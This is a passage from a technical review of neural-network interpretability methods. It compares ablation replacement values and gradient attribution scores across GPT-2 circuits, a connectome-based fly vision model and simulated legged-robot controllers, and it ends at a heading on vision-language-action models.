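Huang used only zero ablation, and acknowledges that some of the damage may come from activations that never occurred in training. Mean ablation can have the same problem. Suppose a head outputs 1 and −1 equally often and the rest of the network squares this number, so the metric is 1 whatever the sign. The head's average output is 0, so both zero and mean ablation reduce the metric from 1 to 0, entirely because they substitute a value the head never normally outputs.

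Replacing a component's output with a real activation from another input can also introduce errors. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from the damage caused by losing information. They imagine a model that uses a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the model would ideally give each of the two answers a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

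Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's original prediction on input $x$, $M(x, v)$ is its prediction with the component held at $v$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x, v)\big).$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the component's output with values that don't depend on the current input, so they delete everything the component conveyed about that input. Replacing the output with $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage, deletes the same information. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the values it might take, so it can't be lower than the damage from $a^*$. Li and Janson attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing.

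The comparison of the methods covered the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object identification task. The counterfactual values came from running the model on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11% | 0.59 |
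| Mean | 0.041 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 0.056 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

On this account, 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component is due to spoofing. In the counterfactual row, the median component's damage was close to the optimal figure, but the average was more than eight times as high, so a few components must do far more damage when they carry the wrong names than when they carry a constant.

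Their verdict on the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand for this task also depended on the replacement value. With mean, resample or counterfactual replacement outside the circuit, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less damage than the handmade one, which makes the handmade circuit look poor. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage.

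Li and Janson also applied the idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Researchers often locate a fact by adding random noise to the words for its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restoring one part of the network at a time to see how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with a fitted constant, which showed more clearly which layers matter. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 brought back 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers exceeded 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise.

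### What a fitted constant measures

Li and Janson aim to measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. Measuring what the component contributed to the model's actual computation may require a different method, because a fitted constant is chosen as a value the rest of the network performs well with, and that value might activate a route the intact model never uses.

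Li and Janson accept this possibility but doubt that a model would have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such mechanisms would waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup name movers weaken that argument, because they are dormant mechanisms for the task in the table. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites related evidence that patching part of an activation can change a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway.

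Ablation with a fitted constant can also miss a component that does the same thing on every prompt. Suppose that a head outputs 5 throughout a task, and the model fails if the head outputs anything else. The optimal constant is 5, so neither optimal ablation nor mean ablation over the same prompts has any measured effect, but zero ablation makes the model fail. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation for a similar reason, to test what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

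Counterfactual replacement can also help identify which heads carry Mary's name. The researcher inserts another name specifically to see whether the answer changes, even though Li and Janson would count some of the resulting damage as spoofing.

Mueller and colleagues compared the three kinds of replacement for finding circuits with edge attribution patching. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, counterfactual values scored 0.03, against 0.29 for means and 0.30 for fitted constants, where lower is better. But they scored all the circuits with counterfactual replacement, which they note favours circuits found in the same way. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any replacement value, counterfactuals scored slightly worse than the others, with 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for fitted constants, where higher is better. Neither result shows that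 one replacement is best for every purpose.

The same replacement can also push results in different directions. Zero ablation tends to exaggerate the importance of a single component, but it can make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components of a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with activations from other inputs. Zeroing also removed components that opposed the answer, which sometimes raised the answer's score above its level in the intact model.

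The replacement value can also greatly affect rankings. When Gong and colleagues used means instead of zeros, single ablation's score for finding the backup name movers rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

Researchers measure a gradient at the component's actual output, so the network doesn't enter an unfamiliar state. But predicting an ablation from the gradient requires extrapolating to a replacement value, and the prediction then combines the effects of lost information and spoofing, just as the ablation does. In the network that squares its input, the gradient at 1 is 2, so gradient times activation predicts that zeroing the head will lower the metric by 2. The true drop is 1, and none of it comes from losing information the network was using.

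Gradients are more useful for finding a good constant. Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) instead derives a direct estimate for a single neuron by approximating the loss on each example as a quadratic curve. If the neuron's activation on example $s$ is $A_s$, and the loss there has slope $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$, the best constant is

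$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as their loss, and its slope is zero in the unablated model. The estimate therefore becomes an average that gives more weight to examples where the loss curves more sharply.

This can fail in the squaring network. If the loss is the squared error in the output, its curvature is the same at 1 and −1, so the formula gives a constant of 0, the most damaging value between them. Gradient descent starting from the average, which is also 0, would stay there because the slope is zero. In practice, then, the damage from a fitted constant is only an upper limit on the smallest damage possible, and some of it may still be spoofing.

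## A fly vision model in which every connection was tested

If the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value, a gradient score has to be checked against a particular replacement. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan checked gradient scores in this way on flyvis, a neural network wired like part of a fruit fly's brain. Flyvis has only 604 kinds of connection, so Dhawan could ablate every one under several replacements and compare the scores with the measured effects.

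### A network built from a wiring map

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built flyvis from a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them. The network covers 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. Its 45,669 neurons sit in 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

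$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + e_i + \sum_j w_c\, \sigma_c\, N_{ij} \max(0, V_j).$$

Here $e_i$ is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive, and $c$ is the pair of cell types that neurons $j$ and $i$ belong to. The synapse counts $N_{ij}$ come from the connectome. Most of the signs $\sigma_c$, which determine whether synapses excite or inhibit, come from data on neurotransmitters. Training leaves the counts and signs fixed. It sets a time constant $\tau$ and a resting voltage for each cell type, and one strength $w_c$ for each connected pair of types. For example, all synapses from type Mi1 onto type T4a share a strength. The network's 1.5 million links between neurons therefore have only 604 adjustable strengths. Dhawan calls all the links that share a strength a connection, and ablates it by setting $w_c$ to zero.

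Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film that comes with the true motion at every point in the picture. A small decoder estimates that motion from the simulated neurons' activity. The decoder receives only one instant at a time, so the fly part of the network has to detect the motion. Training used no recordings from real neurons, yet the models' predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In the models, as in real flies, T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions.

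### What to put in a connection's place

Dhawan measured two responses in ten trained versions of flyvis. The first was the decoded motion along the true direction in response to drifting stripes. The second was the decoded motion in the backward direction in response to stripes that swapped black and white at every step, which makes them appear to move backwards. The effect of an ablation is the drop in the response $M$ as a fraction of its value in the intact network.

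In six of the ten models, the second response was at most about 2% as large as the first. Dividing by such a small number makes the effect sizes unreliable but doesn't change their order.

The replacements differed in what current the receiving neurons got instead of the connection's own:

- Zero replacement supplied no current.
- Held-out mean replacement supplied the connection's average current over six calibration movies, in which the stripes moved in three other directions.
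- Counterfactual replacement supplied, frame by frame, the current the connection had carried during the movie for the other response.

A fourth replacement, used as a check, was the connection's average current over the test movie itself. This replacement leaks information about the input, even though it resembles ordinary mean ablation. Li and Janson count an ablation as total only if the replacement is independent of the input. The average current can differ between rightward and leftward motion, so putting it back can carry information about the stripes' direction to the rest of the network.

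The four replacements required about 145,000 ablations, with three repeats of each test. The repeats were necessary because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. The same 20 connections had the largest effects every time.

The choice of replacement greatly changed which connections were in the top 20. On average, only 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements (zero, held-out mean and counterfactual) for the first response, and 5.3 for the second.

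### Matching the score to the ablation

Edge attribution patching ordinarily estimates the drop from zeroing a connection as its strength times the gradient with respect to that strength. When the ablation also supplies a replacement current $r_c$, the estimate needs a second term. With $x$ for the input currents to all the neurons, Dhawan uses

$$\text{score}_c = w_c \frac{\partial M}{\partial w_c} - \langle \nabla_x M,\, r_c \rangle .$$

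The first term is the estimated loss from removing the connection's own current. The second is the estimated effect of the replacement current, added up over neurons and time.

The second term can reverse a ranking. Suppose the response rises by 0.1 for each unit of current. One connection supplies 12 units during the test movie and an average of 11 during the calibration movies, while another supplies 3 and 1. Their scores are 1.2 and 0.3 for zero ablation, but $1.2 - 1.1 = 0.1$ and $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ for held-out mean replacement. The ranking reverses because the first connection carries a large steady current, which zero ablation removes and mean replacement leaves in place.

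Integrated gradients uses the same expression but averages it along a path. With $R$ for the sum of all the replacement currents, the path is

$$w(\alpha) = \alpha w, \qquad x(\alpha) = x + (1 - \alpha) R .$$

The path runs from $\alpha = 0$, where every connection is off and every replacement current is on, to $\alpha = 1$, where the network is intact. Dhawan averaged over 20 points on this path.

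The table shows how well edge attribution patching predicted the measured effects. AUROC is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of the 20 highest-scoring connections that belong to the true top 20.

| Score built for | Ablation measured | Rank correlation, first response | Rank correlation, second response | AUROC | Precision |
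|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

For held-out means, the rank correlation averaged over both responses was 0.872 with the matched score and 0.126 with the score built for zero ablation. Most of the disagreement here came from comparing a score with the wrong ablation, whereas studies of language models attribute much of the disagreement between gradients and patching to the linear approximation. When Dhawan restricted the comparison to the 100 connections with the largest true effects, matching still raised the correlation from 0.132 to 0.783, so the gap isn't explained by connections with almost no effect,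 whose order is mostly noise.

The AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.933 with the mismatched score to 0.970 with the matched one, and Dhawan concludes that even a mismatched score picks out the important connections. That is fair as a comparison with chance, but when only 20 of 604 connections count as important, AUROC can be high even if many unimportant connections outscore important ones. At 0.933, about 39 of the other 584 connections outscore a typical member of the true top 20, compared with about 18 at 0.970. The 20 highest scores included about 10 of the true top 20 with the mismatched score and 13 with the matched one.

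A researcher who used the matched score to choose 40 connections for ablation would still have missed 18% of the true top 20. With matched integrated gradients, they would have missed 32%. Dhawan had expected inhibitory connections to be especially easy to miss. This seemed right when the leaky average defined the true effects, since 63% of the connections that edge attribution patching missed were inhibitory. With held-out means, that share fell to 50%, close to the share of inhibitory connections in the true top 20s, which was 43% to 46%.

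Integrated gradients also predicted the order of the effects less well. Its matched rank correlations were 0.565 and 0.385 for held-out means, and 0.638 and 0.118 for counterfactuals. One likely reason is that its path turns down all 604 connections together, whereas the ablations removed one at a time. That may also be why it did better on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which ablates many connections at once.

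### A correct list of effects is not a circuit

Dhawan next tested whether the top-ranked connections could reproduce the network's behaviour without the others. The test used eight clips of stripes moving forwards or backwards in four directions. A set of connections reproduced the network's response to a clip if the decoded direction was within 45° of the intact network's, the decoded speed was between half and twice the intact network's, and the neurons' activity stayed within bounds. A set passed if it did this for at least six clips.

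With all other connections set to zero, sets chosen by true effect needed a median of 320 connections to pass, more than half of the network. Sets chosen by integrated gradients also needed 320, and sets chosen by edge attribution patching needed all 604. These medians are probably coarse, because the smallest passing sets had sizes such as 80, 160, 320 and 604, which suggests that Dhawan doubled the size at each step. The true requirement could be well below 320.

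Edge attribution patching predicted the effects of ablating single connections better than integrated gradients did, but it produced worse sets of connections to keep. The two tasks differ because keeping only a small set means removing hundreds of connections together. If 300 connections each accounted for 0.3% of the response, none would stand out when ablated alone, but removing them all would eliminate 90% of the response if their effects added up. Redundant connections would also rank low when ablated alone, because others would compensate for the loss.

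Dhawan searched directly for a good set of connections by repeatedly adding whichever one most increased the number of reproduced clips. In all ten models, the set still did not pass after 60 additions.

The result was very different with the leaky average, where the removed connections supplied their average current from the clip under test. The same search passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections kept. In 13 of those 16 cases, the kept connections contained no route from a photoreceptor to the decoder, so they could not have carried information about the stripes from the eye. The replacement currents must have supplied that information, so passing the search in these cases did not show that a tiny circuit had been found.

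A loose metric also produced small sets. Dhawan first counted a set as successful if it kept more than 80% of the original response to one stimulus, with no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connections met this standard, but some produced more than three times the original response, and the same sets reproduced the responses to at most two of the eight clips. Checking for a route from input to output and setting an upper limit on the response would catch both errors in other networks with little extra work.

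### Circuits made of cell types

The size of a circuit also depends on the unit of ablation. Dhawan ran another search that switched whole cell types on or off, and scored it on the T4 and T5 cells themselves rather than on the decoder's output. For each of the eight subtypes, the score compared the response to stripes moving in the preferred direction with the response to stripes moving the opposite way:

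$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{|R_{\text{pref}}| + |R_{\text{null}}|}.$$

A subtype passed if this index was at least half its value in the intact model and the preferred direction had shifted by no more than 45°. A circuit needed six passing subtypes.

The search started from 21 cell types, including the photoreceptors and the T4 and T5 cells. It succeeded in six of the ten models after adding four to nine types. Those types brought in 71 to 164 connections, and Dhawan could prune all but 13 to 31 of them. With the 184 connections of the starting set, the final circuits had about 200. They may not be the smallest possible, because many pruning steps were close to ties and a different choice could have led to a different circuit.

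The index doesn't measure overall strength, so a circuit can pass even if its responses are much weaker or stronger than the original's. When Dhawan also required the difference between the two responses to stay between half and twice its original size, only two of the six cell-type circuits still passed.

### Fifty models, different answers

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of flyvis with the same wiring and task. Dhawan repeated the cell-type tests on all of them.

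Biologists regard T4 and T5 as the fly's main motion detectors, so Dhawan predicted that no model would reproduce more than two of the eight clips once the output of these cells was silenced. Of the 50 models, 40 reproduced two or fewer, eight reproduced three or four, and two reproduced six. The test probably overstates the models' reliance on these cells as motion detectors, because silencing them also removes eight of the 34 inputs the decoder was trained on.

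The search for cell-type circuits succeeded in 25 of the 50 models. Mi1 cells were in all 25 successful circuits and TmY15 cells in 23, but the other members varied. Keeping only the 32 types that biologists assign to the motion pathways was enough in four models. That set did better than chance, beating all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 models, mostly because the random sets almost always scored zero.

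The models can differ this much because very different solutions perform almost equally well. Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups of models that differed in the behaviour of T4c, a cell type that responds to upward motion in real flies. The group with upward-tuned T4c cells had an average task error of 5.297, the group with downward-tuned cells 5.316, and the group with no directional tuning 5.357. In the downward group, two cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A researcher who ablated connections in one model from that group could describe its mechanism correctly but still be wrong about the fly's.

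Choosing the model with the lowest error does not reliably solve the problem. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower errors tended to have more realistic direction selectivity, with a correlation of 0.60. But Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii retrained such ensembles under nominally identical conditions and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably have the fly's tuning (*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, 2026). The findings are compatible because a real trend across 50 models can still be too weak to identify the right one.

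Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* that none of the pretrained models has correct direction selectivity in all eight T4 and T5 subtypes. Dhawan found one or two models, depending on the stimulus, in which all eight preferred directions were roughly right, so the two studies evidently used different standards. To get a model with the expected tuning, Garcia-Duran and colleagues copied 12 of the 734 trained parameters from the second-best model into the best one. The hybrid has that tuning, but results from ablating its connections would describe a network that no training run produced.

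Dhawan ran the gradient comparison only on the ten models that ranked best on a score stored with the published models. The advantage of matched scores probably holds in the other 40, because it follows from how the scores are built, but the correlations could differ.

### From the model to the fly

The evidence on matched scores comes from one researcher, one architecture and two kinds of striped stimulus. Dhawan wrote predictions into the analysis scripts before running the scripts and reports that many predictions failed, though no outside body recorded the predictions. The held-out averages came from the same kinds of stripes as the test movies, so they may not represent what a connection carries in natural scenes.

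Ablating a connection in flyvis is also very different from damaging one in a fly. Lappalainen and colleagues left out electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity over longer periods. The network has no body, so its motion estimate never changes its next input, whereas a fly that misjudges motion turns and then sees something else.

In one test, the model lacked the behaviour that an ablation would be meant to explain. Real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated dark-to-light gradients, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan showed the pattern in both orientations to all 50 models, and none responded like a fly to both. Flyvis did respond like a fly to a different illusion, in that its output indicated backward motion when contrast flipped. But ordinary image-processing networks with no fly wiring did the same, so this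 response is weak evidence that flyvis uses the fly's mechanism.

Even within the model, an ablation shows what the trained network relies on, which may be more than its wiring requires. Removing a connection leaves the other 733 trained parameters at values tuned for the intact network. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, showed this problem by rotating the wiring diagram of flyvis by 180°. The rotated network can estimate motion almost as well as the original if the decoder also reverses its directions. With the original decoder, its error was 7.01, worse than the 5.77 from reporting no motion. A network with scrambled synapse positions had an error of 5.74, so the test made the nearly equivalent wiring look worse than the damaged wiring. The rotated wiring still ranked below the scrambled wiring in all five models that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps.

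## A walking robot: attribution followed by retraining without the input

Instead of ablating part of a network trained with it, researchers can train a new network without that part, but this tests something different. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this with a simulated walking robot in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They used gradients to rank the robot's sensor signals, then trained new controllers that received only the top-ranked ones.

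### Ranking the sensors

The robot is the A1, a four-legged machine about the size of a small dog, with 12 motorised joints. A small neural network reads the sensors 25 times a second and sets a target angle for each joint. Yu and colleagues trained it in a physics simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They trained separate controllers for trotting, bounding and balance recovery (getting up after a fall).

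Each controller received nine signals totaling 64 numbers. Four described the body (its position, tilt, velocity and rate of rotation), three described the joints (their angles, speeds and torques), and two described the feet (their positions and contact with the ground). The trotting and bounding controllers also received a clock signal that marked the phase of the stride.

To score the signals, Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every input. At each time $t$, they added up the sizes of input $i$'s scores for the 12 joint targets:

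$$G_i(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{12} |\text{IG}_{ij}(t)|$$

They subtracted the overall average from each $G_i(t)$, set negative results to zero and added the rest over the whole movement. A signal's importance is the average of these totals over the numbers that make it up, expressed as a share of the sum for all nine signals.

Joint angles, tilt, velocity and rate of rotation accounted for about 80% of the total importance. The same four signals ranked highest for trotting and bounding at three stride rates and on ground with bumps of up to 3 cm. The ranking changed during balance recovery, with tilt scoring highest while the robot was rolling over and joint angles scoring highest once it was standing.

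The 80% figure exaggerates the gap between the signals, because subtracting the average removes most of the weaker scores. Suppose three inputs have constant scores of 4, 3 and 2. Their shares are 44%, 33% and 22%, but subtracting the average of 3 raises the first input's share to 100%.

The baseline of zero is also a strange choice for the two highest-ranked signals. The controller receives the robot's tilt as a gravity vector that always has length 1, so its three numbers can't all be zero. The knee angles only range from 52.5° to 154.5°, so they can't be zero either. In radians, a knee angle is always at least 0.9 from the baseline, and that distance multiplies its score even if the knee hardly moves. Part of the joint angles' high scores may therefore come from their steady values, much as a steady current inflated some connections' zero-ablation scores in flyvis.

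When Yu and colleagues included the clock signal in the importance calculation, it accounted for 28% of the total in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor. They left it out of the ranking but gave it to every trotting and bounding controller. They suggest the clock signal may explain the low score for foot contact, because the two signals are correlated.

### Training with fewer signals

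Yu and colleagues then trained new controllers with only the top-ranked signals for each skill. The last column compares their performance with that of controllers trained on all nine signals.

| Skill | Signals kept | Inputs, including the clock | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | Joint angles, tilt | 15 instead of 64 | 94.7% |
| Trotting | Joint angles, tilt, velocity | 20 instead of 66 | 99.1% |
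| Bounding | Joint angles, tilt, velocity, rate of rotation | 23 instead of 66 | 93.7% |

The new controllers also did about as well as the originals when a 10 kg box hit the robot and when the robot crossed rubble. Yu and colleagues also used the 23 inputs from bounding to train pacing and galloping, which reached 0.46 and 1.57 metres per second. The 2023 version of the paper, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports only simulated trials, so its results don't show that the reduced controllers work on a physical A1.

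For trotting and bounding, relative performance averages five measures: forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and joint effort. A robot that stood still would do well on the last three and could score around 60%, so forward speed is more informative than the average. When Yu and colleagues trained controllers on only the five low-ranked signals, the robot achieved 11.7% of the full controllers' speed score in trotting and 5.9% in bounding.

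The comparison with the full controllers is flawed because the reduced controllers also had an advantage in training. They started each practice run from poses designed for the skill, whereas the full controllers started from random poses, many of them useless for learning to walk. The figures in the table therefore reflect both the change in inputs and the change in starting poses. The learning curves do separate the two effects during training, because Yu and colleagues also plotted them for reduced controllers that started from random poses.

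Yu and colleagues also didn't test whether a different choice of signals would have worked equally well. There are 126 ways to choose four signals out of nine, and they compared the top-ranked signals only with the full set and with the remaining signals. Retraining without one signal at a time would have taken nine training runs per skill and shown whether each top-ranked signal was needed. Yu and colleagues prefer attribution partly because it requires only one trained controller. They also say that ablation can't rank signals quantitatively, but signals can be ranked by how much performance drops without them.

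### From sensors to internal components

Yu and colleagues scored the controller's inputs, not its internal components. The same method can score components, since integrated gradients works the same way for a neuron's output as for a sensor reading. Unrealistic baselines and redundancy cause problems in both cases.

The retraining test works less well for hidden neurons than for sensors. A controller retrained without a sensor loses that sensor's information unless another sensor also provides it. But if a researcher deletes one of the 256 neurons in a hidden layer and retrains, the other 255 can take over its function. Good performance after retraining would then show that 255 neurons are enough, but would reveal little about what the deleted neuron did in the original network.

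### Removing a signal or retraining without it

Removing a signal from a trained controller tests whether that controller relies on it, while retraining without the signal tests whether a controller can learn the task without it. The two tests can give different results when two sensors carry the same information.

Suppose two sensors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both measure the robot's tilt $t$, and the robot stays upright if the controller outputs a correction equal to $t$. Training could produce any of the controllers below, since they behave identically while both sensors work.

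| Finished controller | Integrated gradients for $s_1$ | Correction after setting $s_1$ to zero | Correction after retraining without $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $t$ | 0 | $t$ |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}t$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}t$ | $t$ |
| $s_2$ | 0 | $t$ | $t$ |

In the first controller, removing $s_1$ eliminates the correction, so the robot falls. Retraining without $s_1$ gives a controller that uses $s_2$ and works perfectly. The gradient score predicts the effect of removal in every row because these controllers are linear, but it gives no information about the result of retraining.

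The two results are still related. Let $J(\pi)$ be the performance of a controller $\pi$, let $\pi^*$ be the finished controller, and let $\pi^*_{-s}$ be the same controller with signal $s$ held at a constant. Since $\pi^*_{-s}$ makes no use of $s$, it is one of the controllers that training without $s$ could in principle produce. The best of those controllers must therefore do at least as well:

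$$\max_{\pi \text{ without } s} J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*_{-s})$$

If removing a signal from the finished controller does little damage, the task can be done without that signal. If even the best controller retrained without the signal fails, the finished controller must have relied on it. But removing the signal can do a lot of damage to the finished controller even when retraining without it would succeed. In practice, a retrained controller can also perform worse than the finished controller with the signal removed, because training doesn't always find the best controller and may reward something other than the performance measure.

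The trotting and bounding controllers trained on the five low-ranked signals failed, so the original controllers probably relied on at least one of the four missing signals. The success of the reduced controllers doesn't show that the original ones ignored the low-ranked signals. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by replacing those signals with constants or with readings from other moments while the original controllers were running.

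The sensors used in balance recovery overlap in this way. One controller trained on only the five low-ranked signals performed about as well as the full one without receiving joint angles or tilt, probably because the five signals include foot positions, which depend on both. However, training on these signals succeeded much less often. The conclusion drawn from retraining can therefore depend on whether one measures how well the best controller performs or how reliably training finds a good one.

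### Removing neurons from finished controllers

Two earlier studies removed internal units from robot controllers without retraining. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), Lillian, Meyes and Meisen studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curving wire without letting the two touch. Its network takes a camera image and outputs how far to move the loop forwards and sideways, and how far to rotate it. They trained the network five times from scratch. In each version, they divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed one group at a time, and measured how the sideways and rotation outputs changed on 24 images.

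Only a few groups had a large effect. Removing a given group shifted the outputs in the same direction for every image. When Lillian and colleagues sorted the 50 groups by their effects, they found six clusters, each with members from at least four of the five networks. They concluded that the networks develop specialised regions, as a brain does.

The evidence for specialised regions is weak. The neurons in that layer never have negative outputs, so one that pushes the loop left on one image can't push it right on another. Some of the consistency therefore comes from the network's design. The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, so neighbouring neurons need not do related jobs. Lillian and colleagues didn't compare their groups with randomly chosen ones. A gradient would have added little, because only one set of weights separates these neurons from the outputs. Gradient times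 activation would therefore equal each ablation effect, apart from any nonlinearity at the output.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, removed single neurons from a controller that keeps a simulated car in its lane. They examined a layer of eight neurons and fitted a decision tree to each one. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the car's speed and its position in the lane.

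The trees for neurons 3 and 4 depended mostly on speed, which matters little for staying in lane, and the tree for neuron 7 showed no pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that these three neurons had little influence on the driving. The table shows the share of the route the car completed without crashing after each removal. The intact controller scored 1.00.

| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
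|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The three suspected neurons were the same three whose removal did no harm. A random choice of three of the eight neurons would have had a 1 in 56 chance of matching, so the trees were informative, at least for this one network. But neurons 3 and 4 both follow the car's speed, so each might make up for the loss of the other. Only removing both at once would show whether the controller needs information about speed.

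The two studies also measured different consequences. Lillian and colleagues tested their networks in an open loop, on recorded images that stay the same whatever the network outputs. This shows which way an ablation pushes a command, but not whether the robot would still finish the wire. Wang and colleagues used a closed loop, in which each steering command changes what the camera sees next. A small steering error can grow until the car crashes, or the controller can correct it on the next frame. Each test was a rollout, a complete run of the controller lasting about ten seconds.

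### Retraining legged robots without one part

In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test parts of a legged robot's controller other than its sensors. They trained robots to imitate recorded movements of people and a dog. The controller has two encoders, networks that condense the last few frames of the recording into a short list of numbers. One captures repeating patterns such as a gait, and the other captures irregular movements. The researchers compared the full controller with versions retrained without one part, and averaged the results over several training runs. The table gives the average error in the robot's velocity, in metres per second.

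| Version | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.302 | 0.323 |
| Without the encoder for irregular movements | 0.329 | 0.321 |
| Without the earlier frames | 0.443 | 0.329 |

The four-legged robot clearly benefited from the earlier frames. On the humanoid, both differences were about as small as the variation between training runs.

Another ablation in the paper resembles the example with two tilt sensors. The final stage of the controller receives the latest frame directly, but the encoders also receive it as the last frame in their sequence. Retraining without the direct copy changed the error in joint angles by only about 1% on both robots. The controller can therefore learn the task without the direct copy, but one trained with the copy might still depend on it heavily.

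A researcher could test whether a finished controller relies on one encoder by shuffling that encoder's outputs across time while leaving everything else unchanged. The outputs would keep their usual range of values but no longer match the current movement. A large rise in error would show that the controller relied on the encoder, even if a retrained controller could manage without it. Shuffling is a form of resample ablation, so it can also insert false information, such as the rhythm of a trot while the dog in the recording is standing still.

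In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) applied retraining to a controller's outputs. They simulated a Go2, another four-legged robot, with a conventional control system that can make it trot without learning. A neural network adjusts that system through five channels: body velocity, the forces on the feet, where the feet land, body height and the timing of the stride.

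Banuş and colleagues trained five more networks from scratch, each with one channel held at a neutral value throughout training and testing, so that the other channels could adapt to its loss. They tested each network by suddenly changing the robot's velocity by 0.5 to 5 metres per second in one of six directions and counting how often the robot stayed up. With the network that used all five channels, the robot stayed up in 77.4% of 6,000 trials.

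| Channel held fixed | Loss of survival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Where the feet land | 10.8 |
| Body velocity | 2.4 |
| Forces on the feet | 1.5 |
| Timing of the stride | 1.1 |
| Body height | 0.6 |

Only the first loss is clearly larger than the random variation in training. Survival varied by about 1.2 points across three full networks trained from different random starts, and Banuş and colleagues trained just one network for each fixed channel.

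The effects also depended on the direction of the push, which the averages don't show. Without control over where its feet landed, the robot could withstand only much smaller pushes to the left or right, but slightly larger ones downwards. Fixing the timing of the stride had little effect overall but made the robot noticeably worse at withstanding upward pushes.

The neutral value limits what each test can show, just as the replacement value does in an ablation. For the forces on the feet, the neutral value was a constant upward target of 125 newtons for each leg on the ground. The small loss therefore shows that the robot can do without learned adjustments to the forces, but not that it can do without the forces themselves.

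Holding a channel constant in the finished five-channel network would be a separate experiment. It would probably do more damage, because the network would not be retrained to compensate with the other channels. The loss of 0.6 points for body height is therefore not evidence that the finished network makes little use of that channel.

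## Language instructions in two robot control models

Researchers can easily retrain a small walking controller without one of its inputs, but retraining a vision-language-action model is expensive. These models have billions of parameters and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction and patched activations in trained models instead of retraining them. They tested π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA. Attribution patching predicted the results of activation patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all in π0.5.

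### From an instruction to a movement

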